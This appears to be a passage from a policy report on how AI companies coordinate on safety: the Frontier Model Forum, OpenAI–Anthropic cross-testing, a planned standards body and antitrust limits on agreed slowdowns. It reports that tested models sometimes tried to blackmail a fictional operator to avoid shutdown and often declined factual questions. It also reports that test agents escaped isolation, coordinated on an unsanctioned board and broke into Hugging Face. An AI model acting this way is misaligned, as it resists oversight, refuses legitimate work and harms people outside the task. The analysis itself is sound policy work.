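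Competitors can sometimes police each other. After a chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies set up Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme that now operates in 53 countries. The American trade association can expel companies that do not comply, but the Commission cites research suggesting that pressure from other executives has mattered more.

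Self-policing can also fail badly when outsiders do little checking. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market, the commission's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.

Because there are few leading AI companies, a version of INPO for them would be easier to set up but harder to run fairly. An executive with a poor grade at INPO faced 25 colleagues who had nothing to gain from his troubles. If only three AI companies took part, he would face two rivals who could profit if his grade leaked. The companies might also go easy on each other, since each would soon be judged itself. A larger membership that included smaller developers, cloud companies and major customers would reduce both problems.

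### Whether an accident would bind them

After Three Mile Island, the public blamed nuclear power in general, and no utility could gain by presenting its own reactors as the safe ones. A serious AI accident would not necessarily hurt every developer in this way. If one developer's AI agents shut down a hospital network, customers might switch to its competitors, who would then profit from the accident and have a reason to emphasise how different their own models were.

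The effect would be closer to Three Mile Island's if people could not tell the companies' products apart, or if the government responded by restricting all of them. An accident involving interactions between several companies' agents might have this effect, because it would be hard to tell who was at fault. The companies would probably cooperate most readily if they expected a law none of them wanted and thought credible self-policing might soften it.

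Governments could create this shared interest without waiting for an accident. A law could make all leading developers contribute to a fund that compensates victims of any one company's model, which would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' precautions. Devanney believes Price-Anderson tied the utilities together in much the same way. The fund could base contributions on inspection results, as NEIL does with premiums, though this would also give companies a reason to hide problems from the inspectors.

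A government could also require membership. The Oil Spill Commission pointed out that the American government could make joining a safety institute a condition of drilling in federal waters. For AI, it might make membership a condition of selling models to federal agencies. This would put less pressure on a company than the threat of closure put on Philadelphia Electric, because a developer could give up government contracts and still sell to everyone else.

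Even a well-designed AI version of INPO would probably be better at raising standards than at slowing development. INPO never asked its members to generate less electricity, and the changes it recommended often helped them generate more, because a well-run reactor breaks down less often. AI companies would have a similar incentive to fix faults that make their products unreliable, but much less reason to accept a peer's advice to delay a model that already worked well enough to sell.

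## Coordination among AI companies

AI developers have made public promises, exchanged warnings about attacks on their models and, in 2025, tested each other's products, but they do not inspect one another as American nuclear utilities do. By the autumn of 2026, the three leading American developers were planning a standards body.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI made the earliest and most generous promise in its 2018 Charter. It said that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that rival and start helping it, because it feared a race late in AGI's development that left no time for precautions. The Charter leaves the details to individual agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

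The race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that such a promise could reduce the risk of disaster. In the model, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 face a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If one of them dropped out to help another, the chance would fall to 37.5 per cent.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (2026), doesn't mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) reported. In it, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects that the company will at times have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI seems to have let the old promise lapse without formally withdrawing it.

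The new wording is weaker because it does not oblige OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. It may also be more realistic, since OpenAI was never likely to declare that it was losing to a company it trusted. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic to work on AI safety, which makes it an obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, but the two companies compete as hard as any in the industry.

### The Frontier Model Forum

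Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum requires members to show that they are building or deploying frontier models and have a record of making them safer.

In March 2025 all six companies signed an agreement on sharing information. Their lawyers and technical staff had spent about a year working out what competitors could tell each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

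- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are tricks for making a model ignore its safety rules, and ways of corrupting its training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to steal or manipulate models, including who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

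A company can usually report a jailbreak without revealing how it trains its models. Reporting a dangerous capability is harder, because other companies learn from the report that the capability is possible.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. They had also used it to prepare guidance and test data for questions whose answers could help either a scientist or an attacker. But this is the Forum's own account, and it doesn't give the number of exchanges or identify a model that became safer. The full agreement is not public, as a participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone enforces it. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that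 doesn't disclose an embarrassing failure probably breaks no rule.

The Forum has at least avoided one fault that the Oil Spill Commission found in the oil industry's trade association, which both lobbied and set standards. The Forum's director told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that it has a policy against lobbying (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they give the government might become public. Companies that are unsure of these rules will tend to share less, whatever agreements they have signed.

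So far the exchange has covered only the six members, but the Forum plans to try it with other frontier developers. The Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (May 2026) also describes how a developer might privately brief a government agency about a new capability or early results from its own tests. Such briefings could give the American government information to send through its incident channel with China, although they too would be voluntary.

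### Rivals test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, all of which were already on sale. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, but neither shared its model weights or explained its training methods.

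OpenAI asked the models factual questions without letting them look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in some tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but gave more false answers. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

Anthropic mostly used simulated conversations and tasks to look for harmful behaviour. It found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own Claude Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with plainly dangerous requests, such as planning a terrorist attack. In scenarios designed to encourage harmful behaviour, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down.

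These results do not show which company's models were safer overall. Each company chose its own tests and had developed many of them while working on its own models, so it may have been better at finding familiar faults than new ones. Still, each company published unflattering findings about itself. The 70 per cent figure shows why a rival's view helps. A developer that counts only false answers might be pleased with a model that rarely gives any, while a competitor might notice that the model often refuses to answer.

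Cooperation on testing also survived a commercial dispute. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests. Both companies could keep testing separate from the dispute because they gave up little by allowing it, since anyone could already buy access to the models. Testing an unreleased model would do more to prevent accidents, but it would give a competitor an early look at the next product.

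It is unclear whether the two companies have repeated the exercise. In the autumn of 2026 both turned to independent evaluators for closer inspection. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of employees. In November, OpenAI named METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

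Checking through a third party such as METR may work better for competitors than inspecting each other directly. METR now has people inside both companies, so it could in principle confirm to each that the other was keeping a promise, without revealing how either trains its models. The companies have not given METR that job, and OpenAI's evaluators work within a scope agreed with the company. But much of the inspection capacity a restraint agreement would need already exists.

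### The break-in and the September talks

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 had joined the attack.

The leading companies had begun to agree on AI rules before this. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). By mid-July all three companies had published plans for regulating the most advanced models. They agreed that independent testers should examine models before release and that a single body should set standards and certify compliance, but they disagreed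 on how much power the American government should have, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

They also had a commercial reason to want such a body. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that the US government had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models during the five weeks in which the three plans appeared. Officials acting without settled rules can disrupt a product launch at any time, so even a strict standard might have seemed preferable.

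The break-in added to the pressure, as did warnings from the companies' own researchers. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In an interview described in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026), Altman said a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe was unacceptable and hinted at a pact with the other developers. It was unclear how anyone would monitor such a pact, or whether it would stop some work entirely or only slow it down.

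Amodei called for a joint slowdown the day after Altman's interview, and later in September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. No joint slowdown had followed by early December. Each company was apparently setting its own pace, partly because American antitrust law makes a joint slowdown legally risky. The public has no agreed measure of how fast either company was moving before, so it would be hard to tell whether either has slowed down.

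The companies made more progress on standards. On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The day before, President Trump had called fears that AI threatened humanity's existence "a hoax".

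### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea for the body came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He expected the industry to provide most of the money, since the body would need to attract leading experts and pay for large amounts of computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

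His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The companies at first wanted federal oversight for their version too, but gave this up when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

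The fullest description of the plan is in 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The body would support third-party tests before a model's release, write rules for reporting accidents and decide what qualifications auditors need. It would also turn the companies' existing voluntary promises into specific standards. This could be its most useful task, because a promise to test a model "thoroughly" means little until someone specifies the tests.

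The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does this. A second set of testers could catch what the first missed, but it could also give the government an excuse to do less, as INPO's inspections did in 1982.

Without federal oversight, the plan differs from FINRA in the features that give FINRA most of its power:

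| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join | Voluntary, as far as is known |
| Government oversight | The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and can review its penalties | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion, which can end a broker's career | Not announced |
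| Governing board | More public members than industry members | Not announced |
| Money | Mostly fees and fines paid by the industry | Probably the industry |

An AI developer that disliked a ruling of the Standards Authority could leave, whereas a broker that resigned from FINRA could not legally carry on its business. The Standards Authority would also begin without a public regulator or an insurer to put pressure on its members, both of which INPO could rely on.

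The companies could create some of this pressure themselves. They might sign contracts that penalize releasing an untested model, or persuade large customers to buy only certified ones. Cloud providers could also refuse to host models that fail. Each step would give the body more power over its members and over companies that never joined, so its fairness would matter more.

Much depends on who runs the body. The founders have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capital investor who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. He could help the body work with an administration that dislikes AI regulation. It would be harder to convince the public that he would stand up to the companies paying his salary, unless only a board outside those companies' control could dismiss him.

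The founders hoped to open the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but apparently had not done so by early December. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went beyond testing and proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

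Such a limit would be a restraint agreement and would be difficult to verify. Models can be far better than people at mathematics and worse at judging when to ask for help, so the companies would first have to agree on what to measure. OpenAI had already called for common measurements and incident reports in September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. If the Standards Authority develops these, it could make later limits possible even without the power to impose any.

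### Companies outside the plan

Only three companies are known founders of the Standards Authority. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but are not among the founders. Elon Musk's AI company belongs to neither group, although Musk publicly supported Amodei's call for a slower pace. No Chinese developer takes part.

An agreement among a few companies could still be valuable. Suppose three of the five companies in the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.4, bind themselves to full precautions while the other two do whatever suits them. With the payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' model, each outsider would lower its safety to about 0.86, raising its chance of winning from 20 to 29 per cent. The overall chance of disaster would be about 8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without an agreement.

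The outsiders benefit most from this arrangement. Each would have an expected payoff of 0.65, against 0.61 for each member, so members might resent taking precautions that protect everyone. But an outsider's expected payoff would rise to 0.68 if all five companies took full precautions, so it has some reason to join if doing so would bring in the last remaining outsider.

The example is more favourable than reality. It assumes members take full precautions, whereas the Standards Authority might require only certain tests. It also assumes outsiders are no more hostile or reckless than members. A company that stays out because it thinks the danger is exaggerated would probably take greater risks than the model predicts.

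### What became of the Seoul commitments

The companies have already tried a broader agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed it at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more signed later. The 20 included all six members of the Forum, Musk's xAI, Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

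Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. The companies had formally agreed to restraint, but each set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

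METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, all among the 20 companies that signed the commitments, though some of the policies came out after the deadline. Mistral, Samsung and the three Chinese companies are not on the list. This is a respectable result for a promise that carried no penalty for breaking it, and the companies closest to the frontier did better than the rest.

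The companies did less well on their promises to pause. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card by a campaign group that favours stricter controls on AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally when they approached a dangerous threshold. Some cited what competitors might do. No company scored above a C- for its preparations against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

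A company has reason to make its pledge depend on its competitors, since if it pauses while a careless rival continues, it may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Promising to pause if competitors do gives them a reason to stop. But companies have mostly weakened their pledges by saying they will continue if others continue, which lets each use the others as an excuse. To change this, they would need common thresholds and a way to learn when a rival had reached one, which the Standards Authority could provide if its founders gave it that task.

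### Chinese and American companies

The Seoul commitments are the clearest case of US and Chinese companies making a shared safety promise. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign at the summit, where OpenAI and Google also signed, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. The commitments did not require the signatories to have any contact afterwards. The Singapore Consensus also had contributors from companies in both countries, but it did not bind those companies.

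In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and be more open about their safety work. Much of this resembles what the American companies had promised, but the Chinese companies did not commit to defining a threshold at which they would stop developing a model.

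The pledge gives the two groups of companies a shared vocabulary, and several important Chinese developers that had not signed the Seoul commitments signed it. It is weaker as evidence of what those companies do. A Chinese company might sign because it takes the dangers seriously or because it expects the government to approve of its signing, and the pledge doesn't provide for outside checks that could show which reason applies.

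American companies have used the Forum to defend themselves against Chinese competitors. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing ways to detect "distillation", according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a business blog that relays a Bloomberg report. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a more powerful one. Meserole warned that distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. In a joint advisory that September, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale.

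Two of the six, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and MiniMax, had signed the Seoul commitments. Copying a competitor's model did not necessarily break those commitments, but it makes American developers less willing to trust the companies in any further agreement. At the G7 summit, Amodei reportedly argued that international cooperation on AI should exclude China, at least on access to frontier models and trade in chips. But he also thinks slowing AI development will eventually require some kind of global agreement.

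The American and Chinese governments are ahead of their companies on incident warnings. They have agreed to set up a channel, while OpenAI has no known arrangement for warning DeepSeek about a new kind of attack. Sharing such warnings also raises a legal concern, since a company might not know which technical details American export controls allow it to send to China.

Sharing warnings about jailbreaks would be a sensible first step. Many Chinese developers let anyone download their models and cannot fix the copies afterward, so a warning would help most before release. An American company would have reason to send one, because criminals can use a poorly protected Chinese model against Americans. The warning could describe the weakness without revealing the American company's fix. Meserole's Forum could pass it on through a neutral research institute if direct contact were politically impossible.

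### The charge that the leaders are protecting themselves

In September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them". His objection is hard to dismiss as hostility to safety rules, because Cohere signed the Seoul commitments and is one of the twelve companies with a published policy.

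Standards could protect the leading companies from both competitors and public oversight. A test that costs $5 million is a minor expense for Google but might use up much of a small developer's budget. Auditors who know the three founders' methods best may treat an unfamiliar approach as unsafe. The founders could also use a weak standard to persuade Congress that a stronger law is unnecessary.

The companies answer that other industries do the same, and Lehane compared their talks to cooperation among airlines, which compete for passengers but help each other with safety. Hassabis's argument for industry money is also reasonable, because a testing body without enough computing power or skilled staff would be useless. The founders can fairly say that they first asked for a body with government oversight and that the administration failed to provide it.

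The airline comparison also supports the critics because, although airlines share lessons about accidents, public authorities certify aircraft and can ground them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommended that governments accept the companies' June proposal but include public officials and civil society in writing the standards, and make those standards enforceable.

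Both sides may be partly right, since a rule can reduce a real danger and also keep out a competitor. Which effect is stronger would depend on the details. The founders could apply the strictest tests only to models above a capability threshold, which would spare most small developers and place the heaviest burden on the founders themselves. They could also base fees on revenue, publish the reasons for each standard, and let a company appeal to people who don't work for its competitors. Giving smaller developers seats would also help, provided they could not use them to lower the standards for everyone.

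## Antitrust law and company agreements to slow down

The American and Chinese governments could agree to slow AI development without breaking competition law, though governments struggle to check and enforce their agreements. If Anthropic and OpenAI made the same agreement, a court might treat it as a cartel, so the companies may have no legal right to make it.

### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 law at the centre of American antitrust, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts have long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains the two main ways courts decide what is unreasonable. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output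 are usually illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win receive three times their damages. A president who favoured a slowdown could tell the federal agencies not to sue or prosecute the companies, but could not stop a state or a customer from suing them.

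Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate it, even if it hopes others will follow. The same is true of a company that stops work because a statute requires it to.

### Test results, standards and delays

Sharing the results of safety tests would probably carry little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a warning about a jailbreak is similar information. The risk grows if the results reveal when a competitor will release its next model or what it will charge.

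Courts usually judge common standards by the rule of reason, because standards can help customers compare products. But companies may also use standards to exclude a competitor. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The Court refused to shield the steel makers from antitrust liability. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also be suspected of excluding competitors if its tests suited only its founders' models.

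An agreed delay is much more dangerous for the companies, because it looks like a restriction of output. Much depends on its design. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers would pause work on a model that failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers would pause work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of four versions:

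| Version | What the companies would do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Low, since there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each signs separately with the same auditor, and pauses when its own or another company's model fails | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still halts another's work |
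| Legal requirement | They obey a law that makes them pause | None |

A company takes the least legal risk by pausing alone, but that is also the least useful option, because it cannot count on any other company to join it. American and Soviet negotiators spent decades adding commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for cheating to their treaties. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that such features would make a pause more effective, but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

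A safety motive might not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The association argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. AI companies that defended a slowdown by saying that competition had become too dangerous would be making a similar argument.

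A court might still be more lenient with AI companies. Judges sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an unfamiliar arrangement, or to an industry that cannot exist without some cooperation, such as sports, where teams have to agree on the rules of the game. Felstead thinks a court might also consider that an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the companies. But even under the rule of reason, the companies would probably have to show that their pause benefited competition and not just safety. A company's lawyer might expect to win and still advise against a pause, because the case could take years and lead to further suits.

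The same problem affects the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival and help it. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but it would need the rival's consent to help, and Felstead concludes that a court might regard the result as an illegal agreement to restrict output. OpenAI might therefore have needed legal protection to keep the promise.

### What two groups of carmakers did

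American carmakers began to work together on air pollution in 1953, as smog worsened in Los Angeles. They ran a joint research programme through their trade association, and from 1955 they shared patents on pollution controls without charging each other. The drawback of this cooperation was that no company could gain much by inventing a better device first.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four main carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development and installation of pollution controls. According to the complaint, they agreed in 1961 to delay a device that captured engine fumes on cars sold outside California, although they could have fitted it a year earlier and some companies were willing to. The department also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California officials that they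 could not install exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by other firms, the carmakers installed exhaust controls on their 1966 models.

The case ended that October in a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The carmakers admitted no wrongdoing, but they had to end the patent arrangement, license their existing patents to anyone for free and stop agreeing to delay pollution controls. The decree also restricted their joint statements to regulators about what was technically possible. This matters for AI because a government that relies on the leading developers for technical advice may be unable to tell when they have coordinated their answers.

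German carmakers did something similar forty years later. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. With a bigger tank, a car can use more fluid and clean its exhaust better between refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about the system. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on tank sizes and how far cars would travel between refills, and assured each other that nobody would compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

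In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. It was the first time the Commission had treated collusion over technical development alone, without price fixing or market division, as a cartel. The companies accepted the findings in a settlement. The Commission also told them it did not object to some of their cooperation, including a standard tank opening, discussions about fluid quality and joint work on dosing software.

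Unlike the carmakers, who held back a technology that would have protected the public, AI companies would be holding back one that might endanger it. The carmakers' cases still show a risk in setting safety standards. Suppose three AI companies agreed to test every model for at least 1,000 hours before release. Any of them could still test for 2,000 hours to attract cautious customers. If they also agreed not to exceed 1,000, the standard would limit safety in the same way the German agreement limited exhaust cleaning. An AI standard should therefore set a minimum and let every company exceed it.

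Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel to the Commission. American law also rewards the first member of a cartel to confess. AI companies that secretly agreed to slow down would therefore have a strong reason to report each other, in addition to the usual temptation to cheat.

### Lawful ways to cooperate

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a 1984 law on research alone, reduces the antitrust risk companies face when they do research together. Courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days, a plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably use this law to develop a test together. It would not help them pause, because it doesn't protect agreements that restrict the partners'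 other research, except where the restriction is needed to protect confidential information.

In 2004 Congress extended the law to standard-setting organisations that are open to interested parties, balance competing interests and let people appeal. A body run by three companies might not qualify. Even if it did, the law's limit on damages would protect the organisation but not the competitors who wrote its standards.

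Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2000 the department issued a favourable letter to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to share information about cyber threats. AI companies could ask for a similar letter before exchanging test results. But the department can change its mind, and a letter does not bind states, customers or judges.

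The Defense Production Act, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggested using to control a centralized AGI project, offers much stronger protection. Section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which Congress has defined to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose, and government officials attend the meetings. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

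It is uncertain whether the same power could support an AI slowdown. The government has generally used the Act to get more of something the country needs, and a court might doubt that it allows companies to produce less. Politically, a president who has called fears of an AI catastrophe "a hoax" is unlikely to sponsor an agreement based on them.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Schiff and Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in July, would let companies share information about threats. It would also explicitly let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, provided that they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for its approval. The risks covered include help with biological weapons, loss of control over critical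 infrastructure, and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways.

The protection has limits. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons. The public would have no right to see the notice, which could make it harder for customers to find out about a delay. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a delay by showing that it would probably increase the overall danger. Since the bill counts some Chinese AI development among the dangers, an attorney general could argue that almost any American slowdown helped China and was therefore unsafe.

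In June Representative Latta had proposed similar wording for the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). His version would require notice to the FTC as well, and would let either agency remove the protection if it determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Companies might hesitate to rely on an exemption that a hostile official could easily take away.

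*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and doesn't mention the clause on agreed delays. Google is quoted there supporting the bill, but it praises the sharing of threat intelligence and work on standards, so its support is weak evidence that it wants to slow down.

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by passing a law that requires a pause once models reach a defined level of danger. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but also the least likely to happen soon. Companies can lawfully campaign for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint lobbying.

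All these routes depend on a government, though to different degrees. Companies in a research venture only have to notify officials, while a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act needs officials to sponsor it. Companies can share findings with little official help, but they need more government permission as they try to restrain each other more.

### The dispute over a waiver

Anthropic asked for more as its worries grew. In 2024 it asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allowed. By June 2026 it said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted such a pause to include well-resourced companies in several countries, with rules for what would trigger it, what would end it and who would decide.

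Amodei's September essay turned this conditional offer into a public campaign. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet within as little as six months, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He wanted the government to mediate and thought some safety conversations between competitors would require a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman offered to match Anthropic's commitment on independent evaluators, as *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law.

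Officials reacted coldly. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said on September 15 that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thought the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing ones cooperate. Ferguson stressed that this was his personal opinion, but Godoy described it as the first public sign of the administration's view. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, and called the exemption they sought "broad", whereas Amodei had called his waiver narrow. The scope matters because letting companies discuss a dangerous test result would exempt much less conduct than letting them decide together when to release products.

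On September 18 four consumers filed a class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) links the alleged agreement to possible harm to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an order to stop the alleged conduct. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their evidence consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's response as an acceptance, and Lehane's remark that the companies had been working together for several weeks as confirmation.

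This evidence looks thin. Executives can agree in public that slowing down would be wise without promising each other to do so, and no joint slowdown followed. The companies can also argue that they were asking for a change in the law, which they are free to do together. But Lehane's remark gives the plaintiffs a reason to ask what the companies said in private.

The lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. According to Stan, the plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent. If a court accepted this, a company that openly asked for legal permission would create evidence against itself. Companies would then have a reason to discuss safety less, or to do so in secret.

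Some critics think the request has little to do with safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. If every company slowed equally, Anthropic would keep its lead, which gives it a commercial reason to want a slowdown but doesn't show that the danger is invented. Even the plaintiffs in California do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

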